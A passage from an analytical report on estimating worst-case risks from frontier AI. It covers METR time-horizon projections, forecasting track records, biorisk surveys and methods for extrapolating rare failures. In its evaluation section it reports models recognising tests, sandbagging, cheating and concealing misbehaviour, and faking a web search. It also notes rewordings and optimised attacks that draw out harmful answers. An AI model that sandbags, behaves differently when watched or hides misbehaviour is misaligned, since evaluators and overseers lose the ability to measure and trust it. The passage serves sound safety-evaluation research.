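On research, METR argued that if engineers must still spend 10% of their former working time reviewing and correcting what the AI writes, they can't work more than ten times faster, however fast the AI is. At 20%, the limit is five times. METR thought review would take more than 10% in at least some areas because the models would remain unreliable. It expected the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time to be about a quarter of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Opus 4.6, the 80% length was 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of the 50% length, so METR's assumption about reliability was more cautious than it needed to be.

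Surviving independently would require a model to do much more than write software. METR's note on the limits of time horizons reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. This supports METR's view that software tests overstate what models can do in messier settings.

Another part of METR's argument weakened within three months of METR making it. METR had cited its own study from early 2025, in which AI tools gave experienced programmers little or no benefit even though the models did well on tests. By February 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described newer models as speeding programmers up materially, so the gap between tests and real work had begun to close. The report added that the true effect was probably larger than its data showed, because some programmers had refused to take part, or had held back certain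 work, to avoid working without AI. METR's conclusion still seems to have held, since a material speed-up is far less than a tenfold one and in June METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

### Missing a median and breaching a bound

Most forecasts of AI progress include a median, which should turn out too low half the time if the forecaster is good. An outcome above the median is therefore not a failure in itself, though commentators often treat it as one. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year had a median of 24 hours. Cotra extended the trend from 2019 to 2025, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had accelerated. An outcome of 30 hours would be above the median but inside Cotra's 60% interval, while an outcome above 40 hours would be outside the interval.

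Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports that in May 2026 Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was about three hours, which matched the median forecast for the end of the year. Because the model reached that level seven months early, the median forecast will almost certainly prove too low. The result doesn't show whether the forecasters' upper estimates were high enough.

### The 2022 tournament

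The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives better evidence, because it collected probabilities for specific outcomes. It asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three were scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

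| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result exceeded some high-confidence bounds as well as the median forecasts. The superforecasters were in effect 97.7% sure that it wouldn't happen by then, so a 97.5% bound based on their forecast would have failed. The experts were 91.4% sure, so a 90% bound based on their forecast would also have failed, but a 95% bound would have held.

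The four outcomes weren't independent. Anyone who thought in 2022 that AI would improve slowly would have been too low on all four, so the table is closer to one large error than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the probability of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. The table shows that careful people with good records can share a large error, and that averaging their forecasts doesn't remove it.

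The forecasters overestimated progress on two climate technologies, so their errors did not all come from caution. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as the machines actually removed.

Over all 38 questions, the typical forecaster did no better than simply extending the current trend or assuming no change. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot but did not clearly beat extending the trend. This is mildly encouraging for METR, whose worst case extends a trend and adds a margin. The Institute also found no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views on catastrophes later in the century, so a good short-term record is little help in choosing between two experts'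 worst cases for 2100.

### A virology test and a condition that came true

In a survey about AI and epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

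The median forecast was off by more than five years, an embarrassing error for something that was about to happen. The actual date may also have fallen outside many respondents' ranges, but the published summary gives medians, so a reader can't count how many ranges included 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert also put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. The survey took place before anyone knew that AI was about to pass. By their own forecasts, these experts should have thought the risk was five times higher once AI passed.

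Later in 2025 the Institute put a similar question about 2028 to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median was again 0.3%. The sample was different and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, so the matching medians don't show that any forecaster was inconsistent. Some may also have assumed that safeguards would offset the danger, as the first group had thought they largely could. But a conditional forecast is most useful if people act on it once the condition is met, and here the estimate looks much the same as before.

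### An error in the other direction

The second survey was part of an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for.

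The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The main question was how many people would complete all three. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the 77 respondents to predict the answer before the results came out.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
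|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four of the 77 people with AI finished, and five of the 76 without it. Chance can't explain the gap between 5.2% and the forecast of 27%, because four successes in 77 make a true success rate above about 13% implausible. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. They overestimated the beginners in both groups, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard something was to learn.

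The median forecast was too high, but this was a safe error for anyone using the forecasts as a worst case. An assessor who had planned for 27% of beginners to succeed would have taken more precautions than the result justified, and those may have been expensive, but no harm would have exceeded what the assessor had planned for.

The trial is a poor source for a new upper bound because so few people finished. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI reducing a beginner's chances or more than doubling them. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and some might have finished given more time. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of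 date.

Forecasters expected models to take years to match virologists on a written test, but it took months. They then expected models at about that level to be a great help in the laboratory, but for most beginners they weren't. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups of participants rated YouTube as their most useful resource. An assessment that reasons from test scores to harm can therefore greatly underestimate how fast scores will rise and greatly overestimate how much practical help those scores imply. These errors may cancel, giving the assessor a reasonable answer without an understanding of either step. If models become better at guiding practical work, as METR found with programming, only the underestimate of progress will remain.

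After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. This range measures how much the forecasters agreed with each other, not how uncertain they were. If it were read as a prediction interval, almost every possible result would fall outside it. In a group of 77, only five successes would fall inside, since four would be 5.2% and six would be 7.8%. The same forecasters' predictions for the original trial had been off by more than 20 percentage points.

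### Which misses people hear about

Surprising failures attract more attention than bounds that hold, so a collection of well-known cases makes forecasters look worse than they are. Suppose forecasters issue 200 perfectly calibrated 95% bounds, of which ten fail and 190 hold. If people publicize eight of the failures but only one in 20 of the successes, readers will see eight failures and nine or ten successes, and will conclude that a 95% bound fails nearly half the time.

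AI forecasts that were too high get less attention than those that were too low. Before METR had published a result for Mythos Preview, *Over eight months of progress in two* forecast a time horizon of 87 hours. It started from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and inferred from other test scores that ability had doubled 2.86 times. The upper end of METR's interval was 55 hours. METR's tasks could not measure such long horizons reliably, so 87 hours could still be right, but it looks too high. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared earlier models' time horizons with their scores on other tests and predicted 16 hours, in line with METR's "at least 16".

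The tournament is less prone to this problem because its organisers fixed the questions in 2022 and analysed every one that had an answer by 2025. But their summary still leads with the olympiad and the other surprises. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and few people will cite forecasters for getting those right.

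## Estimating a model's worst behaviour from a limited number of tests

METR's projection and the companies' inability arguments both start from test results. A test can understate the worst a model will do because it doesn't draw out the model's full ability, in which case even a million repetitions won't reveal what a better test would. The behaviour may also be too rare to appear in the number of tries the tester can run. Even a perfect test of 1,000 queries will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a million.

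### Ability that a test leaves out

Test results depend heavily on how much computing a model may use on each task, usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the results of raising the limit on cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The task length at which leading models succeed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, a sevenfold increase from changing one setting. METR's worst case for OpenAI, on other tasks, allowed for a fivefold rise over about five months.

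An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long job, and billions on a week-long one. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an upper estimate depends mostly on those. Models completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, only when they had at least 30 million tokens. In an earlier study, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million.

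The token limit also makes growth look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI estimates that time horizons are growing about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A forecast that extends the low-budget trend therefore starts too low and rises too slowly.

More compute doesn't help on every test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much more compute than usual on five public tests.

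| Test | Usual limit, tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

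The software gains are small partly because the usual limits were already high. The mathematics figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. But HealthBench scores barely changed with 600 times as many tokens.

Letting models submit repeated answers raised scores on all five tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra tries added 9 points without feedback and 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right. A model attacking a computer usually gets immediate feedback on whether the attack worked, while someone growing a virus may wait days for a result. A hacking test that withholds this feedback could therefore badly understate the danger.

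If scores are still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores were still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models that attempted AISI's hacking puzzles. By contrast, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a low token limit probably didn't explain the model's result.

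The software that connects a model to its tools also affects test results. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at under an hour in OpenAI's Codex software and at 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own setup. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, but a tester with only the Codex result would have greatly underestimated the model's ability. Nobody can rule out that a third setup would do better than both.

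Attackers can also retrain a model if they have its weights. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that eight hours of computing on a high-end chip could improve an agent's score on hacking puzzles by more than 40% of its starting value. To account for such retraining, OpenAI tried to train gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible.

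### Models that recognise a test or hold back

If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, testers will underestimate how bad its worst behaviour is. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of records from every kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

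Asking a model whether it is being tested measures whether it can recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguishes this from whether the model noticed the test while doing the task. It also summarises conflicting evidence on how much a model's behaviour changes when it notices a test. In one experiment, researchers altered models' awareness of being tested, and the effect on their behaviour varied in size and direction. In another, adding or removing models' written suspicions that they were being tested barely changed their answers.

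In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The scenes might explain the difference, since an obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution, and the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. A cautious assessor would still start from 39%. Assessors can't isolate such a rate if a model recognises every test, or recognises tests without writing it down.

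More realistic tests help. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, the model showed signs of test recognition at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in actual use.

A model could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some of five models to do badly under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task reliably restored the lost performance, but better prompts did not. This helps developers, who can retrain their models before testing them. Outside evaluators often can't, and they may not have a correct demonstration of a task that no one has yet done. People had also trained these models to underperform, so a model that learned to do so by itself might be harder to fix.

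METR checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning for sandbagging and found none, but called its own evidence weak. It relied partly on unverified assurances from OpenAI. Among other things, OpenAI said that training had not pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. Even if true, the second assurance covered only the techniques OpenAI knew about.

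OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. But a company catches poorly hidden misbehaviour first, so these incidents are limited evidence that OpenAI would catch a model that hides misbehaviour better.

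AISI now tests models at several token limits and reports how scores change between them. It is also trying to define the smallest token budget beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks. Even at that budget, a new tool or training method could still raise the score.

### Behaviour that is too rare to appear

Suppose a model does something harmful on one query in a million. The chance that a test of 1,000 queries will catch it is

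1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%

In ten million queries, the behaviour should appear about ten times, and the chance that it never appears is about 1 in 22,000. The tester who saw no failures in 1,000 queries can't rule out a much higher failure rate. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 30,000 failures in ten million queries.

The obvious remedy is a larger test on realistic queries. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21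 times the forecast.

Few safety tests allow such a direct comparison with what happened later. But counting a behaviour requires it to occur during the test, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures in a much larger number of queries by using test queries that almost produced a failure. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a query that got a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one.

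In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the likeliest next token, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. Over 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Some of these may be grading errors, because an automated judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once, even if every answer were harmless.

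Jones and colleagues begin by estimating p, the chance that a query produces the behaviour, for each query in the test. They can repeat the query many times and count. If they are interested in one exact answer, they can calculate its chance directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. They then convert p to a score that rises with it:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They rank the scores and keep the ten highest. Let S be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on. They assume that the highest scores follow a straight line,

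ln S = aψ + b

and choose a and b to fit the ten points. In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest query should be roughly a one-in-n query, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Finally, they convert the score back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many values follows one of three types of distribution, and the straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel distribution here, but the method assumes it.

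In a simplified two-point example of the extrapolation, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have at least a 1-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Chance for the riskiest query | Source |
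|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Extending the line magnifies small measurement errors. If the second measurement had been 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60.

The riskiest query is only part of the danger. The chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour is

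1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This can be high even when every p is small, and Jones and colleagues forecast it too.

### How large the errors were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer for up to 500,000 queries, reusing some queries to reach that number. The longest extrapolations covered a factor of about 1,000. A service that handles a billion queries a day is far beyond that range.

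The forecasts for the riskiest query were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Because 72% of them were within a factor of ten, an average that high means the other 28% were typically off by a factor of around 3,000 or more. Many of these errors were in estimates of the tiny probability that the model would produce one exact sentence, so a huge ratio could still be a small absolute difference. In a more realistic but smaller experiment, which counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

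The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If used as a bound, the forecast would therefore fail about one time in three. The method has no stated confidence level, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. Multiplying each forecast by ten would have covered at least 72% of the outcomes, well short of 97.5%.

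Later methods need fewer tests to estimate the chance of failure on an individual query. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers, they could estimate failure chances of around 1 in 10,000. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also make failures more common and then extrapolate back to the original model. In 37 of 41 cases, their estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement.

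Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the worst case on unseen queries, but this was an easy test of extrapolation. They used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the worst case in the other 70%, a set little more than twice as large. The queries were rewordings of 309 requests and were split at random, so most of the unseen queries were probably rewordings of requests that also appeared in the 30%.

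Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found worse results on real prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. They used 44 prompts to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast.

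Those figures were chosen to show the method at its weakest, and the ten highest of 44 scores are hardly extreme. With 5,000 test prompts and other measures, including the length and toxicity of replies, the average forecast was too high on four of five measures. The direction of the error depends on the behaviour, so a developer can't correct the method with a fixed multiplier.

### Where the extrapolation stops applying

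Schwarzer and Niekum trace the method's worst underestimates to kinds of query missing from the test. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case the fitted line describes only ordinary prompts, however well it fits. A deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one attack.

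Users who search for failures make this worse. Jones and colleagues assume that people don't adjust their queries in response to the model's answers, but Angell and colleagues show that even harmless-looking adjustments can greatly increase the chance of a harmful answer. One request had about a 1-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model, while the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings had a 19% chance. A user who found that wording would need about five tries on average to get a harmful answer, and the wording would no longer be rare if the user posted it online.

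The mix of queries can also change without anyone attacking the model, for example when a company adds a tool or attracts new kinds of customers. When Schwarzer and Niekum took their test prompts only from the mildest group and their deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled. Changes in the mix mattered less between OpenAI's successive releases. Williams and colleagues calculate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if their simulation had matched real use in every respect except the mix. They warn against assuming the same after a large change in what models can do.

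A forecast applies to one version of a model. An update can change how likely each query is to produce the behaviour being measured, and can introduce behaviour that no one was measuring, as happened when the calculator habit appeared with GPT-5.1. The developer has to repeat the measurements after each update, including any change to the model's standing instructions.

The method scores one answer at a time, so it is poorly suited to harms that take many steps. Suppose an AI agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful action at each step, and a task takes 300 independent steps. The chance of at least one harmful action per task is then about 0.3%, roughly 300 times the chance at a single step. Real steps aren't independent, since an agent that has acted harmfully once may keep doing so. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user's replies and scoring the whole conversation, but they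 have tested only single exchanges.

### The comparison with a bank's calm years

A tester who leaves out dangerous queries is in much the same position as UBS before its breaches of 2007, when its long clean record came mostly from calm markets. A million ordinary queries can produce a very straight line that has little to do with what a determined attacker will find.

AI testers have an advantage over banks, which can't rerun the past decade with more crises in it. A tester can write hostile queries, or make a model more harmful and correct the results for the change. The corrected results give the chance of a harmful answer to a particular query, but not the number of people who will send that query. For a new model with new abilities, past traffic may be as poor a guide to that number as the years before 2007 were to UBS's losses.

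## How to specify a severe scenario for frontier AI

An assessor who states a worst case for a model that doesn't exist yet has to make assumptions about how people will use it. If the assessor writes those assumptions down precisely, readers can see which dangers the worst case leaves out, and can tell later whether what happened was worse.

### What a usable statement contains

The failures in banking and AI point to eight things a statement needs.

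| Item | A case where it was missing or weak |
|---|---|
| Outcome and its unit | Anthropic rated a risk "very low", which could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million |
| Severity level and its source | OFHEO copied its fall in house prices from a few southern states, and the national fall was larger |
| Period | OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with the tools of August 2025, but people can use the model with later ones |
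| Actors and models covered | METR's worst case covered only OpenAI, and Anthropic's models came much closer to it |
| Conditions | METR excluded breaks in the trend without defining one |
| Probability, or a refusal to give one | The Bank of England gave none for its three scenarios of April 2026, so no outcome could count as a breach |
| Links from capability to harm | Forecasters expected AI to help beginners in the laboratory far more than it did |
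| Range the instrument can measure | METR argued from a 20-hour limit with tasks that could measure about 10 hours |

An assessor can reasonably decline to give a probability for a severe scenario, as the Fed does for the hypothetical recessions in its stress tests. But the assessor should say so next to the scenario's figure, because people tend to read a figure on its own as a limit. The assessor also needs to justify the severity level in some other way, for example by a published rule.

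### METR's projection, rewritten

METR's projection for April 2026 needs less revision than most because it already had a number, a date and a percentile. The version below keeps METR's figures. Its limit on computing power and its rule about breakthroughs are illustrations, not METR's policy.

| Item | In METR's report | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 50% time horizon | 50% time horizon on the same 170 tasks, with METR's agent software, 32 million tokens per attempt and METR's curve; cheating counts as failure |
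| Severity | 13 hours 25 minutes | The same, from OpenAI's past growth and a start 60 days early |
| Period | "By April 2026" | Up to and including 30 April 2026 |
| Models | OpenAI's | OpenAI's, including any it uses only internally; no other company's |
| Conditions | No exceptional breakthrough or especially large increase in computing power | No model trained with over ten times the computing power of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max; a breakthrough counts only if OpenAI reports it before METR tests the model |
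| Probability | 97.5th percentile of projections | 97.5% if the conditions hold; no estimate of whether they will |
| Link to harm | 20 hours is too low for a tenfold research speed-up or for rogue replication | The same, but METR must reconsider if checking AI-written code takes engineers under 10% of the time they once spent writing it, or if agents do as well in messy real settings as on tests |
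| Range | Discussed separately | About 10 hours; a higher result counts as undecided |

The rewritten version specifies whose models count. Aigazine reports a time horizon of roughly 6.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, well within the bound, and the scores of Anthropic's models no longer affect whether the bound held. Someone who worries about AI in general can see that METR hasn't given them a bound and ask for one. The exact date also matters, because if time horizons double every three months, they grow by about 25% between the first and last days of April.

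The rule on cheating prevents anyone from choosing between GPT-5.4's two scores, 5.7 hours and about 13 hours, after seeing them. A more cautious assessor could count cheating as success but would also have to recalculate the bound. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score would then be about 40% higher, which would put the worst case near 19 hours if growth stayed the same.

Forecasters also need to choose the curve in advance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems using a more flexible curve than METR's, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured growth over the easier range could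 overestimate the speed of later progress. METR (2026) notes that as models approach the limits of its tasks, its results depend more on such choices.

The conditions are the hardest part to write. METR previously assessed "incremental" development, which it defined as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. The definition was circular, because any larger improvement would fall outside the assessment instead of contradicting it. METR recognised the problem and said it would define future assessments by inputs, such as time and computing power.

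A gradual speed-up shows why the wording matters. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI itself probably drove much of the acceleration at Anthropic, but has no decisive evidence. Such a speed-up is not clearly a breakthrough or an increase in computing power. If OpenAI's time horizons had sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would have become about two, and the projection from 2 hours 42 minutes would have reached 26 hours instead of 9. METR could have argued under the original wording that the trend had broken, but under the rewritten conditions this result would be a breach unless OpenAI had used far more computing power or had reported a breakthrough in advance.

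Rewriting a scenario can't improve the tasks used to test it. The bound is above the range of the tasks, so METR could use them to show that it held but not that it was breached. A precise time horizon also doesn't determine how much harm to expect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since examined abilities closer to AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. If models became good at this kind of work, a 20-hour limit on software tasks would be much less reassuring.

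### Floors that survive a quiet year

The Fed's 10% floor on peak unemployment keeps its scenario harsh after good years. An AI assessor could set a similar floor on the speed of progress by assuming growth at least as fast as the fastest on record. Suppose time horizons once doubled every three months but have recently taken nine. In six months, a model's 10-hour horizon would grow to about 16 hours at the recent rate, but to 40 at the floor rate. Without the floor, a developer might relax its safeguards after a slow year, just before progress picked up again.

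Assessors could set a floor for damage in the same way. For cyberattacks, the floor might be the $10 billion lost to NotPetya, even if losses in recent years have been lower.

A floor taken from the record can't protect against something worse than the record, and the record for advanced AI is short. The floor may also be too severe if progress has slowed for a lasting reason. An assessor should therefore publish the ordinary estimate too, so readers can see how much severity the floor adds.

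### Margins sized from past errors

Assessors can also add a margin based on how wrong earlier estimates were. AI forecasts usually miss by a factor instead of a fixed number of hours, so errors combine by their logarithms. If measurements are off by a factor of m and forecasts by a factor of f, and the two errors are independent,

margin = e^√((ln m)² + (ln f)²)

METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If six-month forecasts have also missed by a factor of three, and the two errors are independent, the combined margin is about a factor of 3.7, so a central forecast of 10 hours gives a worst case of about 37. If the errors tend to go the same way, the margin is 2 × 3 = 6, and the worst case is 60 hours.

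The margin needs to grow as models approach the limit of what the tests can measure. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is over four times the estimate. Using that factor instead of two raises the margin from 3.7 to about 6, even if the errors are independent.

Few assessors have enough past errors to set a margin this way. When METR made its April projection, it had published forward-looking projections for only about eight months. It could have tested its method on older data, but such a test understates the errors of a method that people chose after seeing those data. Banks and central banks also learned that margins based on errors from a calm period are too small. An assessor with a short record should widen the margin and use a floor as well.

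### Scenarios that differ in direction

The Fed's scenario had interest rates moving in the wrong direction, so a larger margin wouldn't have helped it notice SVB's problem. AI assessors can make a similar mistake if they vary only how capable the model is. Someone could steal a model's weights, or a cheap copy could reach many more attackers, without any model becoming more capable.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues, who built SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks, distinguish three ways AI can help an attacker. It can let them launch more attacks, raise their chance of success, or let them hit more valuable or better-defended targets. Hypothetical figures show how each could quadruple the damage.

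| Scenario | Attacks a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
| More attacks | 4,000 | 2% | $1 million | $80 million |
| Better attacks | 1,000 | 8% | $1 million | $80 million |
| Larger targets | 1,000 | 2% | $4 million | $80 million |

A test based on hacking puzzles would give the clearest warning of better attacks, but it might give no warning of a large increase in simple ones. Defenders would notice that increase first in their own records.

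Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems available during their study increased the harm in seven of nine scenarios. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across scenarios, and neither amateurs nor experts consistently benefited more from AI. These results come largely from AI models simulating experts, not from counts of real attacks, but they give assessors a reason to run several scenarios instead of a single, harsher one.

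### Working back from an unacceptable harm

An assessor can also start with the harm, as in a reverse stress test. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) consider this especially important for AI agents because analysts can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own.

Take the starting point in the table, and suppose it consists of 250 attackers who each make four attacks a year. If $100 million of yearly damage is unacceptable, harm has to rise fivefold to reach it. The chance of success could rise from 2% to 10%, but smaller changes would also be enough:

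375 attackers × 6 attacks × 3% × $1.5 million ≈ $101 million

Each factor has risen by only half, so an assessor watching for a fivefold change in any one of them would miss this. The next step is therefore to look for events that could raise all four together, such as the release of a capable open-weight model. The assessor can then state which changes in the number of attackers, test scores and damage would show that the scenario had begun.

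### "Dark Speculation"

Working backwards still requires someone to think of the harm. For this, Carpenter and colleagues propose an arrangement modelled on an exercise that American insurers already carry out. Under the government's terrorism insurance programme, insurers receive a description of an invented attack and estimate what they would have to pay. One description is of a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, a kind of attack that has never happened. It gives the street corner, time, amount of material and wind, so that each insurer can work out which of its policies would be affected.

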